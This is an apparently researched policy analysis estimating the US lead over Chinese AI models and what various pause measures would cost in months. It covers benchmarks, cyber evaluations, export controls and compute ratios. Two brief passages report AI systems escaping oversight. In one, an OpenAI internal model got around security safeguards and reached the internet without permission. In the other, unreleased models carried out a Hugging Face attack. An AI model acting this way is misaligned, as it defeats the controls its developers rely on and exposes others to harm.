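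None of this brings the lead down to the 1.2 to 1.6 months that the Artificial Analysis index implied for Kimi K3 in July. Those two numbers are the ages of the models that scored just above and below it, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were 37 and 49 days old. Fitted trend lines for US and Chinese models on the same index were 2.9 months apart and would cross in late 2027, whereas on Epoch's index they don't cross. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* attributes the difference to how Artificial Analysis builds its index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, and the firm sets the weights by hand and doesn't adjust for how hard each test is. The analysis concludes that the index measures everyday usefulness well.

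Everyday usefulness matters to a pause because it includes programming skill, which speeds up AI research. Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing efficient code for AI chips. For this kind of work, Chinese laboratories may already have had a tool about as good as any available to the public.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the same index also changed within weeks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 55 at the model's launch in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By December 4, EconoTimes had it at 46 or 47, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, which is about four times the October gap of 3 points. The model hadn't become worse. The most likely reason for its lower score is that Artificial Analysis had replaced the ten tests of the October version with harder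 ones. If so, the wider gap is another example of the ceiling effect.

### Hacking skill and running costs

An average over many fields can hide a large gap in one of them. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a week after its announcement, they found it "significantly below" the best American models at cyberattacks. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two strongest models.

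The other test, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that let the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, while Kimi K3 turned none into such attacks. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, above the 24% of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at such attacks in June.

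The evaluators called these results preliminary and based their overall cyber rating of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison covers more than ordinary customers can get those models to do. Still, cyberattacks by AI agents are one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow down, and neither Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks nor the Artificial Analysis index tests for them. For a government worried about such attacks, the lead in July was larger than the general indexes suggest.

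Most estimates also ignore what a model costs to run. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as good as V4 Pro and no more expensive per token (the word fragments that models read and write). Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It was five weeks older and scored 749 to V4 Pro's 800, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven tests where CAISI could compare costs. So CAISI's evaluation, which found the United States eight months ahead, showed no measurable American lead among cheap models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) names cost and "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies adopt Chinese models.

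A low price per token can instead make the lead look too short. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, but it needed 150 million tokens to complete the October version of the index, compared with 87 million for the median model, according to Artificial Analysis. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that the lead would be longer if evaluators counted such inefficiency. When judging what a pause would give up, the best model at any price matters most, because a laboratory that's racing will pay for it.

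### The day of the comparison

Most estimates date from the launch of an important Chinese model, when the lag is at its shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next such launch. On Epoch's index, counting from the release of the nearest better American model, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on July 16. It was still the best Chinese model on October 22, when the lag was more than seven and a half months. The next day, Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the lag to four and a half months counting from Claude Fable 5, or six counting from GPT-5.5 Pro, which has almost the same score as K3.1 Pro. No Chinese developer appears to have released a stronger model since, so by early December those two lags had grown to about six months and nearly seven and a half.

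An estimate made on launch day is therefore a minimum, and yaroslavvb's series consists entirely of such estimates, from 2.2 months for V4 Pro to 9.8 for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Epoch's averages avoid this problem because they include the lag on every day of a period. The long waits between major Chinese models may get longer. Moonshot usually releases one every six months but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

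Epoch's four-month average for open-weight models is short for another reason. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the frontier was "not significantly better". Scores on the index are uncertain by several points, so an American model can be somewhat better without being significantly better, and the lag is counted only from when a later model is clearly ahead. This helps to explain why the average lag is only four months when the gap in scores is 8 points. Epoch compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart.

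### When parity was announced, and what followed

Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead in 2022, when it introduced its first export controls on advanced chips. The first widely noticed announcement of parity came with the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The Stanford report, which Futurism quotes, dates parity to February 2025, when R1 "briefly matched the top US model", and adds that the two countries have traded first place several times since.

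That was parity in Arena votes, but on Epoch's index the lag never fell below four months, and the gap in points widened in the second half of 2025. In July, Alibaba's best Qwen model scored 145.3, a little over 2 points below xAI's Grok 4. The Chinese record then barely moved until the end of the year, while OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. By then the gap was almost 9 points.

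The second announcement followed Kimi K3. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on July 17, the day after the model was unveiled. The article noted that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's web page-building test and that earlier estimates had put China six to 12 months behind. Chow wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". He also told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects was closer to Epoch's result, putting the lead at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine.

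Two months later the mood in China had worsened. The commentator She Zongming (2026), writing on the Chinese portal iFeng, described a gloomy period in which Chinese companies released only small, fast models. In the same weeks American companies released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and several top-ten lists became almost entirely American. Chinese readers began to ask whether their country's models were finished. She Zongming thought Kimi K3.1 Pro showed that they were not, and it seemed to for a few weeks, until its score on the Artificial Analysis index fell.

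After both announcements, the gap widened again because American companies released stronger models. During a pause, they could respond only with models they had already finished. The fact that earlier claims of parity soon looked premature is therefore weak evidence about how long a lead would last during one.

### The lead in released models in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the evidence supports a backward-looking lead of about six to nine months in general capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about 162 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5.5 Pro, released in late April, and Claude Fable 5, released in June. The lag is seven and a half months counted from GPT-5.5 Pro and six months counted from Claude Fable 5. Kimi's score could be 3 points too high, given its margin of error, in which case the right comparison may be GPT-5.4 Pro and the lag would be nine months. If the score is 3 points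 too low, the lag would be under six months. CAISI's usual estimate of eight months, which is based on different tests, also falls within the range.

The estimates of one to three months deserve less weight, because they come from comparisons made on launch days and from tests that favor the tasks Chinese models do best. They are reasonable for everyday coding and office work. For cyberattacks, joint tests by UK AISI and the US CAISI point to a longer lead than the general figure, but they date from July and used Kimi K3, which Kimi K3.1 Pro has since replaced.

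## What a pause would freeze

The lead of six to nine months is between models that outsiders can use. Laboratories finish models some time before releasing them, so a pause would start from whatever they had already built. It would also stop only the activities its rules covered. A company can stop releasing models but keep training them, or postpone a large training run but continue its research.

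### How long laboratories hold their models

Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* takes the February date from the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, and cautions that the February version may not have been the finished one. According to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), Anthropic withheld the model from the public even after announcing it, and the model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that people believed were highly secure. Ordinary customers first got something comparable on June 9, three and a half months after February 24, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored about a point lower on Epoch's index.

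The gap between internal and public models may have grown since. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, but it doesn't give the difference in months or points. Some of the evidence is public. One of Anthropic's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, with a research version of Claude that outsiders can't use, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. These results don't show the size of the general lead either, because a model can be far ahead in mathematics without being equally far ahead in everything else.

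*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* offered a similar guess in July: that GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 had already finished training, and that the companies were holding them back because the legal position on releasing such models was unclear. Both models were public by late October, so if the guess was right, the companies held them for up to three months.

Much less is known about China. According to the same analysis, American laboratories test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add another month to the gap. This is an opinion, not based on any Chinese completion dates. Chinese companies may also have strong models they haven't released.

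The effect of the two delays on the lead is simple to calculate. Take one level of capability, and let $B$ be the time between the first American and the first Chinese release at that level. If American laboratories hold such a model for $r_{US}$ months before release and Chinese laboratories hold theirs for $r_{CN}$, then

$$\text{internal lead}=B+r_{US}-r_{CN}.$$

Suppose American laboratories hold their models for 3.5 months before release and Chinese laboratories hold theirs for one month. A lead of 6 to 9 months in released models would then be a lead of 8.5 to 11.5 months inside the laboratories. If the delays were equal, the two leads would be the same, and if Chinese laboratories held their models longer than American ones, the internal lead would be shorter than the lead in released models.

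The forward-looking gap is also larger when measured between internal models instead of released ones. In July, Claude Fable 5 was 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3, a gap China would have needed 5.8 months to close at 10.7 points a year. At their usual speed, American laboratories gain about 4.1 points during a release delay of three and a half months, and Chinese laboratories gain 0.9 during a delay of one month. The internal frontiers would therefore have been 8.4 points apart, and China would have needed more than nine months to close the gap.

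A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that the internal lead is up to about three months longer than the public one. This guess is based on a handful of American dates and assumes that Chinese companies release their models quickly.

### When only releases stop

Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. The measure sounds broader in Garekar's account, in which the government kept Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market for a couple of weeks. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic couldn't quickly check its customers' nationality and withdrew the models from everyone, but that is an inference.

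The order restricted access to finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones, so the internal lead didn't depend on it. It might have slowed research if it also shut out the company's own foreign employees, whom the words "all foreign nationals" could cover. Anthropic still had Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on the market by late October. While Fable 5 was unavailable, the American lead in public models depended on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than a point lower on Epoch's index.

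On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Each day of the pause adds a day to the delay before Anthropic's next release. Meanwhile, Chinese models can close in on Anthropic's public models without getting any closer to its internal ones.

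Mills reports that some people in the industry would go further and keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Benchmarks of public models would then be of very little use for measuring the lead. The policy also wouldn't remove the danger that worries Amodei most, since unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

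### What each kind of halt would cost

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that opponents therefore accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated how much delay several versions would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, covers Anthropic's latest steps and Amodei's legislative proposal. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, cover a limit on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable.

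Full automation of AI research is the milestone at which an AI is as good at that research as the best humans. A later milestone is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, and an "intelligence explosion" is that process at its most extreme.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
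| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Capability research capped at 15% of compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

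Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate and say they aren't very confident in any one detail of their proposal. The project also wants a far longer slowdown than Anthropic does, so readers may suspect it of understating the effect of Anthropic's steps. But the mechanism behind the numbers is fairly easy to follow. In Larsen and Dean's account, a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input (such as training compute, experiment compute, or human or automated labor) or makes companies use those inputs less efficiently.

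### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Anthropic moved its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", because American companies usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused training, for two weeks, after the Hugging Face hack. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet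 without permission.

Amodei counts the delay to one model, while Lifland counts the delay to a level of capability. The second delay is much shorter because Anthropic's research doesn't stop. Its researchers can spend the six weeks looking for better training methods, and they may be able to use the idle chips for experiments. The delayed run can then use those methods, so the finished model should be somewhat stronger than the one Anthropic would have started training in November.

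The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If the new model made research 5 to 7 percent faster, that would account for a loss of two or three days in 42. This speedup is calculated backward from Lifland's result, and the true loss may be larger, since Lifland thinks the modeling slightly underestimates the delay.

A longer ban on large training runs would work in a similar way at first. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines "overhang" as how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if allowed to, especially by using more compute for training. A limit on training leads to rapid progress later if the limit ends suddenly and progress can return to where it would have been. New chips and better methods would both help progress recover. But the recovery comes only after the ban, so China could still move ahead while the ban lasts and then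 lose its lead.

### Keeping new models out of research

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz describes this wait as an experiment, and Amodei describes it as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it substantially.

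A 14-day wait costs more than a six-week training delay because it applies again and again. Suppose researchers must always use AI that is $L$ days old. Every increase in research speed that comes from better AI then arrives $L$ days late. If research runs at speed $v_0$ when the rule begins and at $v_1$ when it reaches the milestone, and better AI accounts for the difference, the time lost is approximately

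$$L\times\ln\frac{v_1}{v_0}.$$

The wait gives up no lead if AI doesn't speed up research. It gives up $L$, the length of the wait, if research becomes 2.7 times as fast along the way, and $2L$ if it becomes 7.4 times as fast. Lifland's estimates for the 14-day period, two weeks and four weeks, equal $L$ and $2L$. The formula is a simplification and not the AI Futures Project's model. It slightly overstates the loss from long waits, and the estimates for 60 to 90 days are a little below $L$ and $2L$.

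How much of the lead a pause would give up therefore depends heavily on how much AI contributes to the current pace. METR attributes 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, arguing that Anthropic would also have given its researchers more computing power to match the extra work they could do. If Tadepalli is right, a waiting period would give up less of the lead than METR's figure suggests, and a limit on research compute would give up more.

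Lifland's estimate for 60 to 90 days also rests on an assumption he calls generous, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might get around it with a series of small improvements, each below the threshold, which would shorten the delay. Anthropic's own 14-day rule applies only to Anthropic, so OpenAI can use a new model for research on the day it finishes training.

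The project had proposed a much longer wait in August, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Companies could use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. That is at or beyond the top of the range for the lead in released models, so American researchers would be working with AI roughly as capable as the best Chinese models, even though their companies had much better ones.

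### Cutting the research itself

In the example company that Larsen and Dean describe, capabilities research takes 64 percent of all compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. Their cap would reduce the research share to 15 percent and move the difference to other uses, such as serving customers and safety work. An independent auditor would check the company's figures.

Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives a sense of the effect:

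$$\text{software progress}\propto(\text{labor})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

Cutting research from 64 to 15 percent of total compute leaves less than a quarter of the research compute. With labor unchanged, progress falls to about 52 percent of its former speed, since $0.234^{0.45}\approx0.52$. At that speed, a company loses a year of progress in roughly two years, so Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay is at least plausible. Labor wouldn't stay constant for long if AI did more of the work, and total compute would grow.

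*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that the cap takes effect immediately, while a waiting period has most of its effect later. The formula for the waiting period gives the same pattern, since at the start $v_1$ has barely moved away from $v_0$ and the loss is close to zero. A pause of a few months that consisted only of a waiting period might therefore hardly slow American progress before it ended.

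A complete halt stops all improvement in frontier capabilities, including in models that companies never release. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest enforcing it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. They see this as a stopgap, to be followed by a rule reserving at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the companies publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. They would eventually prefer a limit on risk, such as less than 1 percent existential risk per month, judged by outside assessors. It is impossible to say in advance how much progress that limit would prevent, because a company with a convincing safety case could go ahead at full speed.

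Each of these delays shortens the American lead in reaching a milestone by the same amount, as long as China's date for reaching it doesn't change. Anthropic's training delay would shorten a six-to-nine-month lead by two or three days, even if every American company copied it. A national 14-day waiting period would shorten it by two to four weeks, and one of 60 to 90 days by two to five months. The 15 percent cap would shorten it by about a year, more than the whole lead in released models and slightly more than the eleven and a half months at the top of the internal estimate. These comparisons assume that today's lead still exists when the milestones are reached, which is far from certain if AI is by then doing most of the research in both countries.

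## The lead in computing power and what it is worth in time

During a pause on new frontier models, American companies would keep their chips and could install more unless the rules prevented it. The American lead in compute could therefore outlast the lead in models, and it would affect how fast the United States recovered after the pause. China's compute would limit how fast its laboratories could catch up during the pause. Estimates put American compute at 5 to 10 times China's, and one set of Epoch's figures implies 14 times. The estimates differ mostly because they have different dates and count different chips.

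### Which chips the estimates count

For 2024, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same shares in a data set of large computing clusters. China's true share may have been higher. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. In late 2025, the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave a ratio of 10 to 1.

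Counting by ownership gives a larger ratio. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%. That is about 14 to 1, but the Chinese figure omits smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had by then brought into China computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022), about 3% of the world total. Including the smuggled chips raises China's share to a little over 8% and lowers the ratio to about 9 to 1.

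Epoch AI's newest figures, from *Geopolitics of AI* (October 27, 2026), use customs records to count AI compute by location. Since 2022, 72% of that compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is about 7 to 1, the same ratio Dan Wang gives in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, from November. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought, uses 9 to 1.

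Neither count includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that was already true at the end of 2025, the 5% of the world total that Chinese companies had acquired legally was slightly more than half of what they could use. Their total would have been about 10%, and the ratio again about 7 to 1.

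Comparisons in gigawatts make the American lead in computing power look smaller than it is. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share in Epoch's ownership data at about 11% when measured in electric power, twice its share of computing power, probably because the chips China can get do less computing per watt.

| Date | What the estimate counts | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
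| 2024 | Advanced AI chips, AI Futures Project | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Late 2025 | Total computing power, Astral Codex Ten | – | – | 10 |
| End of 2025 | Chips by owner, without smuggling, Epoch AI | 71% (five companies) | 5% | 14 |
| End of 2025 | The same, plus smuggled chips | 71% (five companies) | 8% | 9 |
| October 2026 | Chips by location since 2022, Epoch AI | 72% | 10% | 7 |
| October 2026 | AI compute, Parrack | – | – | 9 |
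| November 2026 | Compute capacity, Wang for the Hoover Institution | – | – | 7 |

The best estimate of the ratio in computing power for late 2026 is between 7 and 9, and the lower figure better reflects what Chinese laboratories can actually use.

### Export controls and the ways around them

Chips are the main input in which China is far behind. Adamson, Khan and colleagues point out in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that China produces more science and engineering PhDs than the United States and has several times the electricity generation capacity. But TSMC makes the world's best chips, and since 2022 American rules have barred it from selling advanced ones to China. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. China's own factories can't yet make up the difference.

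The United States has made an exception for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the current Blackwell line. Sellers have been able to get licenses since December 2025, but they must certify that exports to China won't reduce the supply to American customers, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

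China also restricts these imports because it wants its companies to buy domestic chips. In August it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American license is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. The Information reports in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Kessler has since pressed the bureau's staff to approve sales faster.

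Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips add about 6% of the computing power that smugglers had probably brought in by the end of 2025. Critics of the sales had worried about far larger numbers. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

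Epoch estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways. It started from known cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of resellers in China by their sales, which gave about 700,000. Nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected, so Epoch allows for anything from 10 to 80%. Its 90% interval for the total therefore runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The ratio by ownership would be almost 11 to 1 at the low end of that interval and less than 6 to 1 at the high end.

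More recent evidence favors the upper half of that range. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If that figure includes cooling and other overheads, it corresponds to about a million H100s, or to more computing power if many of the chips are newer. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces some of the supply to university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. Customs records are also consistent with smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

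Renting chips abroad, unlike smuggling, was generally legal until recently. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

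The government tightened the rules twice in 2026. On May 31, BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a license whenever the buyer's ultimate parent company is in China, wherever the buyer is located. Officials disagree about whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad could previously buy the chips without one, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On November 19, an interim rule on rented chips took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

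Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule that requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", or only about 760 H100s, and linked data centers count as one. Data centers already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

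If BIS enforces the rule strictly, Chinese laboratories could lose much of the compute they rent, though not the chips already in China. Moonshot expects that losing all its foreign compute would at least double the time between its major models. However, the most likely outcome in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2, is a middle path between robust enforcement and bargaining with China.

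The Institute for Progress, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, projected how much compute the United States and China would each add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Nvidia could also sell China a version of its Blackwell chip, only about twice as much. The second scenario looks closest to what happened, because licensed sales have been small and smuggling has probably continued. If the United States adds 10 times as much compute as China, a lead of 7 or 9 to 1 in total compute would slowly grow, which fits Wang's observation that the gap is still widening.

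### Converting the ratio into years of growth

One way to express a compute lead in time is to ask how long ago the United States had as much compute as China has now. If American compute grows $g$-fold each year, a ratio of $R$ is worth

$$Y=\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

years. A tenfold lead is worth about 1.7 years if compute grows fourfold a year, and 1.4 years if it grows fivefold.

Growth has recently been slower than that. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

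| Annual growth | 7 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (chips sold per quarter) | 2.1 years | 2.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 3.3-fold (total capacity) | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 4.1-fold (training of notable models) | 1.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |

A given ratio is worth more time when growth is slower, because building up the same advantage takes longer. The first two rows of the table suit a comparison of whole countries, and at those growth rates a ratio of 7 to 9 is worth roughly 1.6 to 2.4 years. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while the leading laboratories take a rising share of the chips, and Epoch AI expects that to become harder within a few years. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold lead is worth one to two years. Two years is consistent with the table, but one year would require compute to grow tenfold a year.

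These gaps measure how long ago America had the compute China has now. If the ratio is rising, China's compute is growing more slowly than America's, and China will take longer than the table shows to reach America's current level. Unlike the gap between models, the compute gap need not start to close when a pause begins, because American companies could keep installing chips.

### Converting it into research speed

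Parrack instead estimates how much faster a laboratory with more compute can do research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Speed rises less than compute because research can only partly run in parallel. The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so the estimate is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the compute doubles research speed.

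The lead from a speed advantage grows over time, so the advantage has no fixed value in months. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory start level and the American one works 1.9 times as fast. After a year, the American laboratory has made progress that would take the Chinese one almost 23 months, so the Chinese laboratory needs nearly 11 more months to reach the same level. This is the forward-looking gap. The backward-looking gap is less than six months, because the American laboratory reached its rival's current level a little over six months into the year.

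Two other estimates roughly support the square-root rule. Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which Tadepalli used, raises research compute to the power of 0.45. With equal labor, 3.5 times the compute gives 1.76 times the speed. The AI Futures Project models an extreme case in which AI increases the number of researchers a thousandfold, each as good as the best humans, while compute stays the same. Research becomes only 25 times as fast, which implies a labor exponent of about 0.47. If doubling both inputs doubles the speed, the compute exponent is 0.53, and 3.5 times the compute gives 1.94 times the speed. But these exponents are forecasters' modeling assumptions, and no experiment has compared the progress of otherwise equal laboratories with different amounts of compute.

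Company spending suggests that compute matters more. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. In a formula of this type, a company that divides its budget efficiently spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. OpenAI's spending would imply an exponent of about 0.86 for compute, which would make research 2.9 times as fast. Both figures are probably too high, since OpenAI also needs compute to serve its customers. However, the exponent could rise as AI does more of the research, because compute would then provide labor as well as experiments.

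On Epoch's index, the American frontier has risen only 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese one, which suggests a smaller advantage than Parrack's 1.9. Chinese laboratories have been learning from American ones, so the index doesn't refute the square-root rule. But 1.9 is a poor guide to how far the countries will move apart while Chinese laboratories can still copy American methods.

The same exponents make talent more important than the AI Futures Project suggests. It argues that even if China had two to four times as much research talent as the United States, the effect would be negligible compared with its 25-fold speedup. But with an exponent of 0.47, that much extra talent would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, and the upper figure would offset a 3.5-fold disadvantage in compute. The Project argues more convincingly that China may not have a talent advantage, because American laboratories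 recruit worldwide. Wang adds that many Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay and more compute.

### Why the lead in models is only months

A national compute ratio of between 7 and 9 is worth about two years of growth in compute, yet the best Chinese models are only six to nine months behind. This is partly because no American company has the whole country's compute. In 2025, the AI Futures Project put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5 to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google also needs chips for search, advertising and cloud customers. The national ratio therefore overstates any one laboratory's advantage, which Parrack puts at 3.5. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a 3.5-fold lead is worth about 11 months.

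American laboratories probably also use a larger share of their compute to serve customers than Chinese ones do. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so other companies can run them for users on their own chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, an American company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. If a Chinese competitor spent 80%, a 3.5-fold advantage in total compute would shrink to 2.8-fold in research compute, a lead of about nine months.

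The other part of the explanation is that methods spread. Researchers can learn a lot about a rival's model by using it and by reading papers and other documents about it, and companies hire each other's staff. The AI Futures Project thinks this is why all the large companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Chinese laboratories also develop methods that save compute and borrow them from one another. In written testimony to a House committee in April, Kyle Chan gave the example of DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation and memory a model needs. Z.ai and other Chinese laboratories have adopted it.

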